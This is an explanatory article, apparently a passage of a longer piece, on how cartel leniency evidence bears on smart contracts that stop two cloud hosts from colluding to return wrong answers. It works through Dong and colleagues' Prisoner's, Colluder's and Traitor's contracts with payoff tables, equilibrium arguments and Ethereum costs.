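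Somebody undercut the agreed price in 97% of the cartels formed under leniency, and none lasted past its first round. Only about half of the players who undercut the others and won the market then reported the cartel, although reporting cost just one point.

Leniency made the surviving cartels more stable in the Stockholm and Rome experiments but broke cartels up in Amsterdam. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the Amsterdam players, who kept the same partners throughout, never regained trust after an early betrayal. They think their own players, in Stockholm and Rome, could learn from a price war with one partner and keep their agreement with the next.

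*Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) reviews the experiments that followed. The most encouraging one for secret sharing is a 2015 study by Bigoni's team, in which leniency worked even when the authority never caught a cartel by itself. Chen and Rey's model predicts that immunity alone would fail in that case, but the players may have avoided cartels for fear that their partners would report them. Chowdhury and Wandschneider found that leniency works better when detection is rare and the fine is high than when detection is frequent and the fine is low. This is also encouraging for a client that can demand a large deposit but rarely detects collusion.

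Other results in the review are less favourable. Leniency failed in standard auctions, and when Clemens and Rau excluded ringleaders from it, more players became ringleaders. Leniency also had little effect when players could write whatever they liked to each other, as in Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek's *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (2020). Hosts can also talk freely, so this result may predict their behaviour better than experiments in which players could exchange only prices.

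### Counting cartels that nobody has caught

Real firms do inform on their partners. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with a firm seeking immunity. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 rested on leniency applications.

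It is harder to find out whether the prospect of betrayal stops cartels from forming, because a rise in discoveries could mean that authorities are catching a larger share of cartels or that firms are forming more of them. Researchers can learn something from the timing, since an early jump in discoveries after a leniency programme starts points to better detection, and a lasting fall below the old level points to deterrence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 cartels form each year and the authority finds a fifth of the 100 in existence, which is also 20 a year. If a leniency programme doubles the share it finds, discoveries jump to 40 and then drift back towards 20 as the stock of cartels shrinks. If the programme also halves the number of new cartels, discoveries still jump to 40 but then drift down towards 10.

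Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model that draws this kind of inference and applied it to every cartel indictment and similar charge in the US over 20 years. His tests are consistent with both more detection and more deterrence after the 1993 reform that made immunity automatic. But a researcher using this method cannot easily separate the effects of leniency from those of other changes made at about the same time. Sauvagnat (2010), in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, notes that Congress had raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990.

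European evidence is weaker. Brenner studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the 1996 notice, fines rose and investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but the Commission did not discover more cartels. The cartels it did discover had not lasted longer either. Harrington and Chang had argued that they should have, because an effective programme breaks the fragile cartels first and leaves the durable ones to be found. Sauvagnat attributes the difference from Miller's result to the design of the 1996 notice, which did not reserve full immunity for the first informer. A later study by Hoang and colleagues, summarised by Hinloopen and colleagues, found more self-reports after the Commission changed this rule in 2002.

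The Commission decides few cases a year, so researchers keep reusing the same ones, and every EU country came under the new rules at once, which leaves these studies without a comparison group. A panel study of up to 59 countries, which Sokol summarises, avoids the second problem because countries adopted leniency at different dates. It found that leniency raised business people's ratings of their country's antitrust policy by 10% to 21%, but those ratings measure only opinions about deterrence.

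Firms also adapt to leniency programmes. Marvão found that repeat offenders received larger reductions in their EU fines, which suggests that they had learned to use the programme. Heim and colleagues found that firms bought more minority stakes in domestic companies after their country adopted an effective leniency programme. They may have done this to hold cartels together, since a firm that owns part of its partner loses money when the partner pays a fine. A client might therefore want to forbid its hosts from owning shares in each other.

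### Fewer firms are confessing

Lapenta counts 65% fewer leniency applications in 2021 than in 2015 across 51 jurisdictions. The pandemic, which stopped surprise inspections, accounts for only part of the fall, because applications were already down 42% in 2019. They then recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, according to OECD (2025). In 2024 they fell 20%, according to the OECD's ten-year review, which leaves out US applications. The review's yearly changes together put 2024 a little over a third below 2015.

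Borrell and colleagues show in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019) that cartel discoveries usually rise after a country adopts leniency and then fade. They argue for an optimistic reading, that leniency has left fewer cartels to report. Lapenta doubts this because studies in the EU and the US suggest, on strong assumptions, that the share of undetected cartels has stayed high and fairly stable.

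Customers' lawsuits are another suspected cause. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues describe how Lufthansa received full immunity for reporting an air-cargo cartel, and the railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. In their laboratory experiment, liability for damages made cartels rarer but more stable once formed. The added stability disappeared when the informer was exempt from damages. Marvão and Spagnolo blame "leniency inflation", in which so many members of a cartel get reduced fines that none needs to hurry to report it.

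Authorities may also have come to rely too much on confessions. If they move staff from detective work to leniency cases, firms have less to fear from staying silent. Lapenta thinks no single cause is enough to explain the decline.

### From price-fixers to hosts

Some of this evidence applies well to counter-collusion contracts. A client deals with a few known firms, as in the two-player game, and can write the reward into the contract before any firm is tempted to collude. It can also promise the informer a fixed sum, which avoids the uncertainty of the early US programme.

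The cartel evidence, however, comes from a crime that goes on for years. Members have to adjust prices and check one another for cheating, and each contact gives someone a new chance to defect and creates evidence that an informer can hand over. In South Korea's first rewarded case, in 2005, an informer named the executives of six firms that sold welding rods, said where they met and described their agreements. Two hosts could pool their shares in a single exchange and never discuss it again, which might leave an informer with little evidence. In the laboratory, players could trigger the fine by pressing a button, without having to provide evidence.

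The experiment closest to a single exchange is by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which groups of three played only once. Bigoni and colleagues report that leniency made cartels rarer in that experiment, but that players offered a reward formed them more often than players who faced only fines. Many apparently meant to betray the others and collect the reward. Such traps do little harm in a price-fixing game, because the cartel collapses and customers pay less. But if hosts must reconstruct the secret before either can prove anything, every trap exposes the secret, and the client still has to pay the reward.

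## A contract that sets two hosts against each other

A host that joins a collusion only to betray it does almost no harm when the task is a computation. If one of two hosts secretly sends the right answer, the client sees a mismatch, pays a third party to redo the task, and recovers the cost from the cheating host's deposit. Dong and colleagues use this approach in their first design, the Prisoner's contract. They then wrote the Colluder's contract to show how two hosts could defeat the Prisoner's contract.

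### Bounties before smart contracts

Paying a contractor for being right when its partner is wrong is an older idea. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008), Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues considered projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of alien life. Some volunteers had modified the software to claim more credit, and one modified version returned bogus results without doing any computation.

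A lazy contractor can often guess the answer to such a task, because "no aliens" is nearly always right. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore ask each contractor to return a hash (a short fingerprint) of every intermediate step of the calculation. Only a contractor that has run the program can produce the right hashes. Dong and colleagues suggest the same method and assume that a plausible wrong answer costs nothing to invent.

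The organiser, whom Belenkiy and colleagues call the boss, then gives the same job to two contractors and checks it only if their answers differ. Suppose the job pays 100 and costs 60 to do. Two honest contractors earn 40 each, while two that return the same invented answer earn 100 each. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since neither contractor gains by switching strategy alone. The boss can remove the cheating equilibrium by offering a bounty of more than 60 to a contractor that was right when the other was wrong. Working while the partner cheats then earns 40 plus the bounty, which is more than the 100 from cheating. Belenkiy and colleagues recommend a bounty at least as large as the pay, which is enough whatever the job costs.

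The boss also draws a new pair of contractors for every job, so that they cannot build up trust with a regular partner. A coalition that controlled 5% of the contractors would fill both places in only one job out of 400. A client that hires two named cloud companies lacks this protection, because it isn't drawing from a large pool.

In *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (2014), Khouzani, Pham and Cid considered a client that can check only some of the answers itself. They first tried to make joint cheating less profitable than joint honesty by having the client check some answers even when the two hosts' answers matched. But two colluding hosts act like a single host, so the client does better to hire one, check it at the same rate and save the second payment.

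A bounty did work, because it gives each host a reason to betray the other. In one version, the client checks some of the mismatches and pays the bounty to whichever host was right. Suppose the job costs each host 60, the client pays each host exactly 60, and the bounty is 240. Two hosts that cheat together earn 60 each. A host that betrays its partner spends 60 doing the job and collects the 240 only if the client checks, so it earns 60 on average if the client checks half the mismatches and more if the client checks more often. The client must be able to pay the bounty, but it never has to when both hosts are honest, because their results always match.

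### The terms of the Prisoner's contract

Dong and colleagues wanted the cheating host, not the client, to pay for both the check and the bounty. They objected that the fine in Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme might not cover those costs. Their own Prisoner's contract binds a client and two hosts, and a smart contract holds the money.

The client chooses the task and sets three deadlines. It promises each host a payment *w* for the correct answer, and the work costs each host *c*. As before, *w* = 100 and *c* = 60. Each host must lock up a deposit *d*, here 320, by the first deadline. If either host doesn't, the contract ends and the program returns any deposit the other made.

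Both hosts must answer by the second deadline. If the answers match, the client pays each host 100 and returns the deposits. If neither host answers, the client keeps both deposits. If the answers differ or only one host answers, the client must call a trusted third party, which redoes the task for a fee *ch*, here 250, and rules that any host with a wrong or missing answer cheated.

If the ruling is that one host cheated, the client takes that host's deposit of 320, pays the 250 fee out of it and gives the remaining 70 to the honest host, which also gets its pay and its own deposit back. If both cheated, the client takes both deposits and pays the fee from them. If neither did, the client pays both hosts and the fee. To protect the hosts from a client that does nothing, the program pays every host that delivered an answer and refunds its deposit once the third deadline passes.

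When only one host cheats, the client collects 320 and pays out 250 in fees, 70 as a bonus and 100 for the work, so it gets the right answer for 100 instead of the usual 200.

Anyone can read a public blockchain, so the hosts do not post their answers there. Each host sends its answer to the client privately and posts a commitment on the blockchain. The commitment is a sealed version of the answer that reveals nothing about it and that the host cannot change later. If the two answers match, the client posts a short proof that the sealed values are equal, which the network can check without opening them. Dong and colleagues ran the contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, in 2017. All the steps cost about $0.65 in transaction fees, or $0.88 with a dispute.

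### Why the right answer always pays more

A host can send the right answer, send the wrong answer that the two hosts have agreed on, or do anything else, such as sending a different wrong answer or no answer. The table gives the host's profit in each case.

| The host sends | The other sends the right answer | The other sends the agreed wrong answer | The other does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
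| The right answer | 40 | 110 | 110 |
| The agreed wrong answer | −320 | 100 | −320 |
| Anything else | −320 | −320 | −320 |

The right answer gives the highest profit in every column, so a host does not need to guess what the other will do. The close contest is in the middle column, where the other host is keeping its promise to cheat. Dong and colleagues write *z* for what a lone honest host earns:

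*z* = *w* − *c* + *d* − *ch* = 100 − 60 + 320 − 250 = 110.

Joining in the cheating would earn *w*, which is 100. Honesty wins if *z* is greater than *w*, which reduces to

*d* > *c* + *ch*.

Here 320 is greater than 310. Equivalently, the bonus of *d* − *ch* = 70 must exceed the 60 that a host saves by skipping the work. A deposit of 300 would still deter a host from cheating alone, since it would lose 300 instead of earning 40. But the bonus would be only 50, so a host that expected its partner to cheat would make 100 by joining in and 90 by betraying it. The deposit must therefore be large enough to fund the bonus as well as to deter a host from cheating alone.

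The deposit has to be large. Because the third party's fee is higher than the two hosts' combined pay, the deposit must always exceed the cost of doing the job plus twice what one host is paid for it. A host with many clients would have to lock up a deposit for each at once. Dong and colleagues concede that this takes a big cash reserve, and suggest pooled contracts or insurance as possible remedies.

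Dong and colleagues prove that when the deposit is large enough, the game has a single sequential equilibrium, in which both hosts send the right answer. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each host would get 100 if they cheated together, but each ends up with 40. The third party never has any work to do, and Dong and colleagues compare it to a "fleet in being", a navy that affects the enemy's plans without leaving port.

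### Answering an invitation to cheat

*Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (1/2)*, the authors' plain-language account from Newcastle University, describes how a host might respond if the other proposed cheating together. A host that refuses earns 40 by working honestly and always loses 320 by cheating alone. A host that joins and keeps its promise earns 100 if the proposer is sincere, but loses 320 if the proposer sends the right answer to collect the bonus. A host that joins but secretly does the work earns 110 if the proposer is sincere and 40 if not, so this is never worse than refusing.

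For a ringleader that intends to cheat, a successful proposal raises its profit from 40 to 100, a gain of 60, while a betrayal lowers it to −320, a loss of 360. By the rule for when a proposal is profitable, the ringleader should go ahead only if the chance of betrayal is below 60 / 420, or about 14%. A follower that follows the reasoning in the table will always betray it.

The Prisoner's contract also makes unprofitable a plan that Khouzani and colleagues acknowledged but left open, in which two hosts agree that one will win the bounty and then share it. The winner would earn 110 and the other would lose 320, so together they would lose 210, whereas honest work would earn them a joint profit of 80. Splitting the bonus cannot make up the loss because most of the cheat's deposit goes to the third party.

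Khouzani and colleagues also mention that one host could do the work and pass the honest result to the other. The client would still get the right answer, but it would have paid for a second computation that was never done. Even this requires the second host to trust the first under the Prisoner's contract, because the first could hand over a wrong answer, submit the right one and collect the bonus.

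### The Colluder's contract

All of these results depend on the hosts being unable to make binding promises to each other. Cartel members cannot make them because they cannot go to court. But two hosts that already have their money in a smart contract can write another one, which holds deposits and enforces their promises without a court. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* explains that a host cannot persuade a selfish partner by talking, but can do so by arranging to lose money if it breaks its word.

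In the Colluder's contract, the ringleader and the follower name the wrong answer that both will send to the client. The ringleader pays in a deposit *t* plus a bribe *b*, and the follower pays in *t*. In this example, *t* = 410 and *b* = 30. Both payments must arrive before the client's deadline for answers, so each host knows the other is committed before sending an answer. If one payment is missing, the program refunds the other.

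After the client's contract has settled, the program pays out according to what each host sent to the client:

- If both sent the agreed wrong answer, each gets its deposit back and the follower also gets the bribe.
- If only one did, it takes everything, which is both deposits and the bribe.
- If neither did, each host gets back exactly what it paid in. Dong and colleagues note that punishing both here would not change the equilibrium.

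The two contracts together produce the following profits, with the ringleader's first in each cell and the follower's second.

| | Follower sends the right answer | Follower sends the agreed wrong answer | Follower does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleader sends the right answer | 40, 40 | −330, 120 | 110, −320 |
| Ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer | 90, −300 | **70, 130** | 90, −730 |
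| Ringleader does anything else | −320, 110 | −760, 120 | −320, −320 |

If both hosts keep the agreement, the client sees matching answers and pays each 100. After the ringleader pays the 30 bribe, it has 70 and the follower has 130. Betrayal paid best under the Prisoner's contract, but here a follower that sends the right answer loses 300, because it still receives 110 from the client but forfeits its 410 deposit to the ringleader.

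### Why neither host backs out

Dong and colleagues work backwards from the last decision. The follower's profit is highest in the middle column of every row, so once it has signed, it sends the wrong answer whatever it expects from the ringleader. Knowing this, the ringleader keeps the agreement, because that earns it 70, while sending the right answer would earn −330 and anything else −760. The follower will sign because it earns 130 by colluding and would earn 40 honestly. The ringleader will therefore propose the deal, since it earns 70 by colluding and would also earn 40 honestly. Colluding replaces honesty as the only sequential equilibrium.

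This depends on two conditions besides the one the client already imposed on *d*. The first is *b* < *c*. Cheating saves the ringleader 60, which is its collusion gain *V* before the bribe, so it would have no reason to start the collusion if the bribe took all 60. The follower also saves 60, so it would accept a smaller bribe or none at all.

The second condition is

*t* > *z* + *d* − *b*,

which here means a deposit of more than 110 + 320 − 30 = 400. It comes from the bottom row of the table, where the ringleader double-crosses the follower by sending some other wrong answer or nothing. A follower that sent the right answer would then earn *z* = 110. A follower that kept the agreement would lose its 320 to the client and collect the ringleader's deposit and bribe, ending with *t* + *b* − *d* = 120. The deposit has to make the second figure larger. It thus acts as insurance, so that the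 follower does better by keeping its word even to a partner that cheats it.

Hosts that have some trust in each other can collude with a much smaller deposit. If each already expects the other to send the wrong answer, the follower earns 130 by doing the same and at most 110 by betraying the ringleader, so the bribe alone is enough to stop it from defecting. The ringleader would earn 70 by sending the wrong answer. If it sent the right one instead, it would collect 110 from the client but lose the bribe and its deposit, leaving 80 − *t*. Given those expectations, any deposit above 10 is enough for both to collude. But with a deposit that small, honest answers from both are also an equilibrium, so each host relies on the other to choose the dishonest one. The bound of 400 removes that uncertainty, but a client should not treat it as the smallest deposit colluders could use.

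Under the Prisoner's contract alone, a 14% chance that the follower would send the right answer was enough to deter the ringleader from proposing collusion. With the Colluder's contract in place, the ringleader would earn 90 in that case, more than the 70 it gets from a loyal follower, because the follower's deposit more than replaces the one it loses to the client. This kind of betrayal therefore no longer deters the proposal, however likely it is.

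### Why a bigger bounty does not help

The same device defeats the earlier schemes. In the example for Belenkiy and colleagues, a bounty of 100 lets a contractor earn 140 by betraying its partner and 100 by cheating with it, so a side deposit of just over 40 makes loyalty the better choice. Assigning a new partner for every job does not help if the two can find each other, because the program enforces the deal even between strangers who will never meet again. In the example for Khouzani and colleagues, betrayal earns at most 180, when the client checks every mismatch, and cheating together earns 60, so a deposit above 120 makes loyalty the better choice. Khouzani and colleagues had warned that their analysis assumes hosts cannot commit to one another, and Dong and colleagues show that hosts who can commit can make collusion the equilibrium.

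Dong and colleagues spent about $0.42 to set up and run the Colluder's contract in their test. The larger burden is the money the hosts must lock up. In the example, the ringleader has 760 locked in the two contracts and the follower 730, for a job that pays 100. Only hosts with that much spare cash, such as large cloud companies, could sign at the full deposit. If both hosts keep the agreement, they get all of it back except the ringleader's bribe.

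The client could respond by demanding a larger deposit. If it asked for 420 instead of 320, a lone honest host would earn 210 instead of 110, and the colluders' deposit would have to rise from above 400 to above 600. But the colluders can deposit more, and the client can then raise its demand again, in what researchers at Newcastle University call an endless loop. This also favours the colluders, because a higher deposit in the client's contract ties up honest hosts' money on every job, while the colluders need the deposit in their own contract only when they cheat.

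The one gap in the Colluder's contract is that its program checks only the hosts' answers, so it cannot punish a follower that sends the agreed wrong answer and also tells the client about the deal. A larger bounty does not exploit this gap.

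## Paying the follower to report

In the Traitor's contract, the third design of Dong and colleagues, the follower tells the client about the collusion in advance. The follower can still keep every promise it made to the ringleader in the Colluder's contract, and in return for the report, the client refunds what those promises cost. This resembles leniency for the first cartel member to confess, with a reward added.

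### One host, two answers

Without a refund, a follower would have no reason to report a deal it had signed. In the running example, the job pays 100 and costs 60 to do, and a recomputation costs 250. The follower deposits 320 with the client and 410 in the Colluder's contract, and the bribe is 30. A follower that stayed silent would earn 130. If it reported the deal and sent the agreed wrong answer, it would lose its 320 deposit and keep the 30 bribe, for a net loss of 290. If it reported the deal and sent the right answer, it would forfeit its 410 deposit, for a net loss of 300.

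Under the Traitor's contract, the informer gives two answers. It sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, the only place where the Colluder's program checks, so the informer gets its 410 back and collects the bribe. It also sends the right answer to the client under the Traitor's contract. This answer shows that the informer did the work, and entitles it to compensation for the deposit it is about to lose.

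The client signs only with the first host to report, because Dong and colleagues think it too generous to forgive both members of a two-host collusion. The client pays in

*w* + 2*d* − *ch* = 100 + 640 − 250 = 490.

The 490 reward covers the informer's lost deposit of 320, its pay of 100 and the bonus of 70 that a lone honest host would earn. The informer deposits *ch*, the 250 fee for a recomputation, and loses it if the report is false. Because the 490 is already in the program, the client cannot take the report and then withhold the reward. If the client does nothing by the final deadline, the program gives the informer both the 490 and the 250.

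The informer must make its moves in a fixed order:

1. It waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid in 440, its deposit plus the bribe.
2. It reports to the client. It may add the address of the Colluder's contract and the agreed wrong answer.
3. It signs the Traitor's contract with the client, and both pay in their money.
4. Only then does it sign the Colluder's contract and pay in 410.
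5. It sends both answers before the client's deadline, and the client calls in the third party even if the hosts' answers match.

If the follower reported before the ringleader had paid, the ringleader could drop the plan and send the right answer, which would make the report false. If the follower signed the Colluder's contract before reporting, the client might have no time left to sign, or the ringleader might have reported first.

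### Four ways to settle

The third party's ruling, together with the informer's private answer, decides who gets the money in the Traitor's contract.

| The third party finds that | The informer's private answer | The client's 490 goes to | The informer's 250 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither host cheated | Right or wrong | The client | The client |
| Only the informer cheated | Right | The informer (100) and the client (390) | The informer |
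| Both hosts cheated | Right | The informer | The informer |
| Anything else | – | The client | The informer |

The third row shows the collusion that the contract targets. The client takes both hosts' deposits, 640 in all, and pays 250 to the third party and 490 to the informer. It gets the right answer for a net cost of 100, instead of the usual 200. In the other rows it spends at most 200.

The second row protects an informer that sends the agreed wrong answer when the ringleader breaks the agreement and sends the right one. The third party then finds that only the informer cheated. The informer loses its 320 to the client, but it receives 100 for its work and collects the ringleader's deposit and bribe from the Colluder's contract.

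A false report falls in the first row. The reporter earns 40 from the job, loses 250 and ends at −210. If the other host cheated on its own, the reporter would earn 110, the same as it would have earned by working honestly and reporting nothing. A host therefore cannot gain by falsely reporting collusion.

In Dong and colleagues' design, the client signs the Traitor's contract even if the informer can prove nothing, because the payments depend only on the ruling.

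### Why silence earns less

The next table compares two followers that have signed the Colluder's contract and send the agreed wrong answer. One stays silent, and the other also reports.

| The ringleader sends | Silent follower earns | Informer earns | Ringleader earns if the follower is silent | Ringleader earns if the follower reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 120 | 160 | −330 | −330 |
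| The agreed wrong answer | 130 | 140 | 70 | −350 |
| Anything else | 120 | 550 | −760 | −760 |

Reporting earns the follower more in every row, but only slightly more in the middle one, where the ringleader keeps the agreement. There a silent follower earns *w* + *b*. An informer loses *d*, receives *w* + 2*d* − *ch* from the client, spends *c* on the work and still collects *b*. Its total is

*w* + *d* − *ch* − *c* + *b* = 100 + 320 − 250 − 60 + 30 = 140.

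The margin over silence is therefore

*d* − *c* − *ch* = 320 − 60 − 250 = 10.

This is positive whenever *d* exceeds *c* + *ch*, a condition that the Prisoner's contract already imposes.

How much more a follower earns by reporting than by staying loyal does not depend on the bribe or the colluders' deposit. An informer collects the bribe just as a loyal follower does, so a ringleader that raised it to 1,000 would only pay its betrayer more. This stops the client and the colluders from outbidding each other's deposits. A further contract between the hosts would be pointless if it depended only on their answers, but not if it punished the report itself. Newcastle University's account goes too far in calling any further contract pointless. Its reason is that each host's payoff depends only on whether it cheated once the client has called in the third party.

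### Why no ringleader makes the first move

The proof works backwards. A follower that has signed all three contracts earns most by sending the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, whatever the ringleader sends. If the ringleader expects a report, it can choose only between losses of 330, 350 and 760. One step earlier, the follower earns more by reporting than by staying silent. Before that, it chooses to join because joining and reporting earns at least 140, while refusing earns 40. The ringleader can foresee that proposing the deal would cost it at least 330, while honest work would earn it 40, so it proposes nothing. Neither the Colluder's contract nor the Traitor's contract comes into force, and the client pays 200 for two honest computations.

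Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium, though one step of the proof needs a correction. They have the betrayed ringleader send the agreed wrong answer, but under their payoffs this is its best choice only if the colluders' deposit *t* exceeds *z* + *d*, which is 430 here. With a deposit of 410, a ringleader that expects a report loses less by sending the right answer. The conclusion still holds, because the ringleader does far worse than an honest host whichever answer it sends.

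The prediction does not depend on the follower being perfectly rational. With a bribe of 30, a successful collusion raises the ringleader's profit from 40 to 70, a gain of 30, and a report lowers it to −350, a loss of 390. The risk of betrayal did not deter the ringleader under the Colluder's contract alone, but now the ringleader should propose the deal only if it thinks the chance of a report is below 30 / 420, or about 7%.

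A ringleader might also propose collusion as a trap, report it, and wait for the follower to sign. If the follower signed without trying to report first, the ringleader would earn 80, twice the profit from honest work, and the follower would end at −290. A follower that tries to report before signing avoids the trap. The client rejects its report because the ringleader reported first, and the follower then refuses the deal. This makes the ringleader's report false, and the ringleader ends at −210.

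### Whether the report has to stay secret

In Dong and colleagues' program, the message that opens the Traitor's contract names both the informer and the Colluder's contract. On a public blockchain, the ringleader could read this message before the follower had signed the Colluder's contract. By then the ringleader's 440 is already in that contract, which doesn't return money to anyone early. If the follower goes on to sign, the ringleader can use the knowledge only to reduce its loss from 350 to 330. This is another reason for the follower to wait until the ringleader has paid before opening the Traitor's contract.

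Later designers have not wanted to rely on this. Wang, Ren and Song, in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification*, describe a "secrecy dilemma" in schemes that reward secret betrayal, and have the host report before the colluders have a binding deal. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a study of collusion among robots and other physical agents, the informer reports from an anonymous address and at first withholds its detailed evidence, because its partners could otherwise retaliate or take its deposit. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) adapts the Traitor's contract to a protocol in which parties find the items their private lists have in common. The client puts the contract on the blockchain ahead of time and opens a sealed commitment only for the host that reports.

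### How much a margin of 10 can absorb

An informer takes risks that a silent follower doesn't. For example, the third party might wrongly reject its private answer, and the informer would then lose the client's whole 490. If it thinks the chance of this is more than 10 / 490, about 2%, silence is the better choice. Dong and colleagues assume that hosts are risk-neutral, and say that a client can adjust the deposit for hosts that are not.

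They also assume that both hosts have the same, publicly known cost. If the follower's cost were 75 instead of 60, reporting would earn it 5 less than silence, so it would stay silent. The client therefore has to base the deposit on the host with the higher cost. The follower has a stronger reason to report if the proposal arrives after it has done the work, because it can no longer save the 60. Silence then earns it only 70, while reporting still earns 140.

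Dong and colleagues also assume that the blockchain's currency keeps a stable value while the contracts run. The informer earns a bonus of 70 in that currency for work that costs it 60 in ordinary money, so the bonus would no longer cover the work if the currency lost more than a seventh of its value. Ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from about $90 in May 2017 to about $360 by the time of Newcastle University's post, and a currency that volatile can also fall quickly.

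The client can widen the margin by raising the hosts' deposit. A deposit of 420 gives a margin of 110, which the colluders cannot cancel by raising their own deposit. But honest hosts then lock up another 100 on every job.

The client might do better to add its own money to the reward. A betrayal costs it 100 instead of the usual 200, so it could pay the informer another 100 without exceeding its budget, and the margin would again be 110. It would have to lock up the extra money only after a report. With large rewards, partners may take turns reporting each other, as Chen and Rey found for cartels. Here the two hosts together lose 210 from a betrayal, mainly because the third party takes 250, and earn 80 from honest work. The client could therefore add almost 290 without making a staged betrayal as profitable for the pair as honest work.

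### The test on Ethereum

Dong and colleagues tested all three contracts on Ethereum in May 2017. Ethereum measures the work of running a program in units called gas, and users pay for each unit in ether. The researchers paid two billionths of an ether per unit when one ether was worth $87.32, so the dollar figures are now out of date.

| Contract | Gas | Cost in May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's, without a dispute | 3.8 million | $0.65 |
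| Prisoner's, with a dispute | 5 million | $0.88 |
| Colluder's | 2.4 million | $0.42 |
| Traitor's | 3 million | $0.53 |

A collusion that ended in a report would have used all three contracts and a dispute, costing about $1.83 in total. The informer would have paid only about four cents of that to join the two later contracts and deliver its private answer, so fees would have erased the margin only on the smallest jobs.

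Storing a contract's code on the blockchain was the most expensive step and made up about two thirds of the cost of the Traitor's contract. A client with many tasks could avoid most of this cost by resetting an old contract. Resetting the Prisoner's contract cost $0.01, compared with $0.40 for a new copy, but reuse makes it easier for outsiders to link a client's jobs. The price of ether later rose, but Newcastle University expected fees to rise by a smaller proportion because an upgrade to Ethereum had made the cryptographic steps cheaper.

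The test showed that the programs run and cost little. It involved no real cloud companies with money at stake, so the claim that a follower would report depends on the game theory.

### When the answers are right and the secret is gone

The payoffs also depend on what a recomputation can reveal. Dong and colleagues aim to protect the correctness of a computation but not confidentiality. Both hosts receive the whole task, and so does the third party if the client calls it in. A client that had split its data between two hosts to hide it would have to give the data to a third firm to settle a dispute.

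The Traitor's contract fails if two hosts pool their shares of a secret but still return correct answers. When an informer truthfully reports the collusion, the third party redoes the work and finds no error, so the program treats the report as false and the informer loses 250.

In *ETHTID* (2021), a council holds shares of a key and discloses the key on a schedule. The paper notes that a mechanism like Dong and colleagues' could deter early disclosure only if the smart contract could efficiently check the information that the colluders would have to share.

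Even for ordinary computations, the third party must be able to get the same result as an honest host. Dong and colleagues therefore require deterministic tasks, which always give the same output for the same input. The client can make many random programs deterministic by supplying the starting value for their random choices. Differences between machines are harder to remove. If two honest hosts round numbers differently, their answers will not match, and the third party may rule that one or both cheated. An honest host could then lose 320. The tasks also can't be urgent, since a blockchain may take a long time to process each step.

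### A third party worth bribing

The third party's ruling determines the payoffs, and a false ruling can be worth more to a host than the third party's fee. If the informer has reported and both hosts have sent the wrong answer, an honest ruling leaves the ringleader at −350, while a ruling that neither cheated would leave it at 70. The ringleader would therefore pay up to 420 for the false ruling, and the third party earns only 250 whatever it decides. The false ruling would cost the informer 250.

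A dishonest client could profit from the same weakness. If the third party conspired with it and ruled that two honest hosts had both cheated, the client would save 200 in pay and the conspirators could split 640 in deposits. Larger deposits make the hosts more honest but also make this fraud more profitable. Dong and colleagues assume the client is honest and acknowledge that dropping this assumption would require significant changes to the contracts.

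*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) considers a client and a checker that jointly accuse a host to avoid paying it. In its design, the client and the host choose the checker together at random, and both sign the choice. The host can contest a ruling, and a checker that loses the contest pays a fine. Dong and colleagues' contracts give hosts no such appeal. Adding one would also make the ringleader's bribe riskier for the third party, because the informer could challenge the false ruling.

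### Money from outside and money up front

The payoffs leave out anyone else with an interest in the result. Suppose a competitor of the client promises each host a sum *B* if the client accepts the wrong answer. A follower that reports the collusion would lose this money, so the deposit must now exceed *c* + *ch* + *B*. With the deposit at 320, any outside payment above 10 is enough to keep the follower from reporting. If the payment were 1,000, the deposit would have to exceed 1,310. Dong and colleagues' remedy is a larger deposit, but the client has to guess the size of the bribe to set it.

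The hosts do not have to trust the outsider to pay, because a smart contract can hold the reward. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) describes an attack on a blockchain whose operators would all behave honestly if they could not collude. The attacker puts the reward into a smart contract on a separate system. Each operator that joins adds a deposit, which it loses if it backs out, and the contract signals the operators to attack once enough voting power has joined. A client that watched only its own blockchain would not see this coordination.

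The deposits also tie up a lot of money. A follower that reports has 320 locked in the Prisoner's contract, 250 in the Traitor's contract and 410 in the Colluder's contract, a total of 980 for a job that pays 100. The client has 940 locked up, including 450 that it pays into the Prisoner's contract at the start to cover both hosts' pay and a possible dispute.

The ringleader can exploit this because it chooses the size of the colluders' deposit. It could pick a sum that the follower can just afford, so that the follower no longer has the 250 deposit it needs to report. The client can respond by requiring a smaller deposit from the informer. Any deposit above zero is enough to deter a rational host from filing a false report, and the full 250 is needed only to cover the client's cost of checking one. With a smaller deposit, though, a malicious host could file false reports to run up the client's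 bills.

Reputation could in principle replace deposits. During the review of Dong and colleagues' paper, someone asked whether hosts could sign every message, so that a client could publish proof of a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues replied that this works only if the hosts do not collude, since the client would otherwise never notice the error, and only if exposure harms the hosts. Some hosts could avoid that harm by changing their identities.

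### When the same hosts meet again

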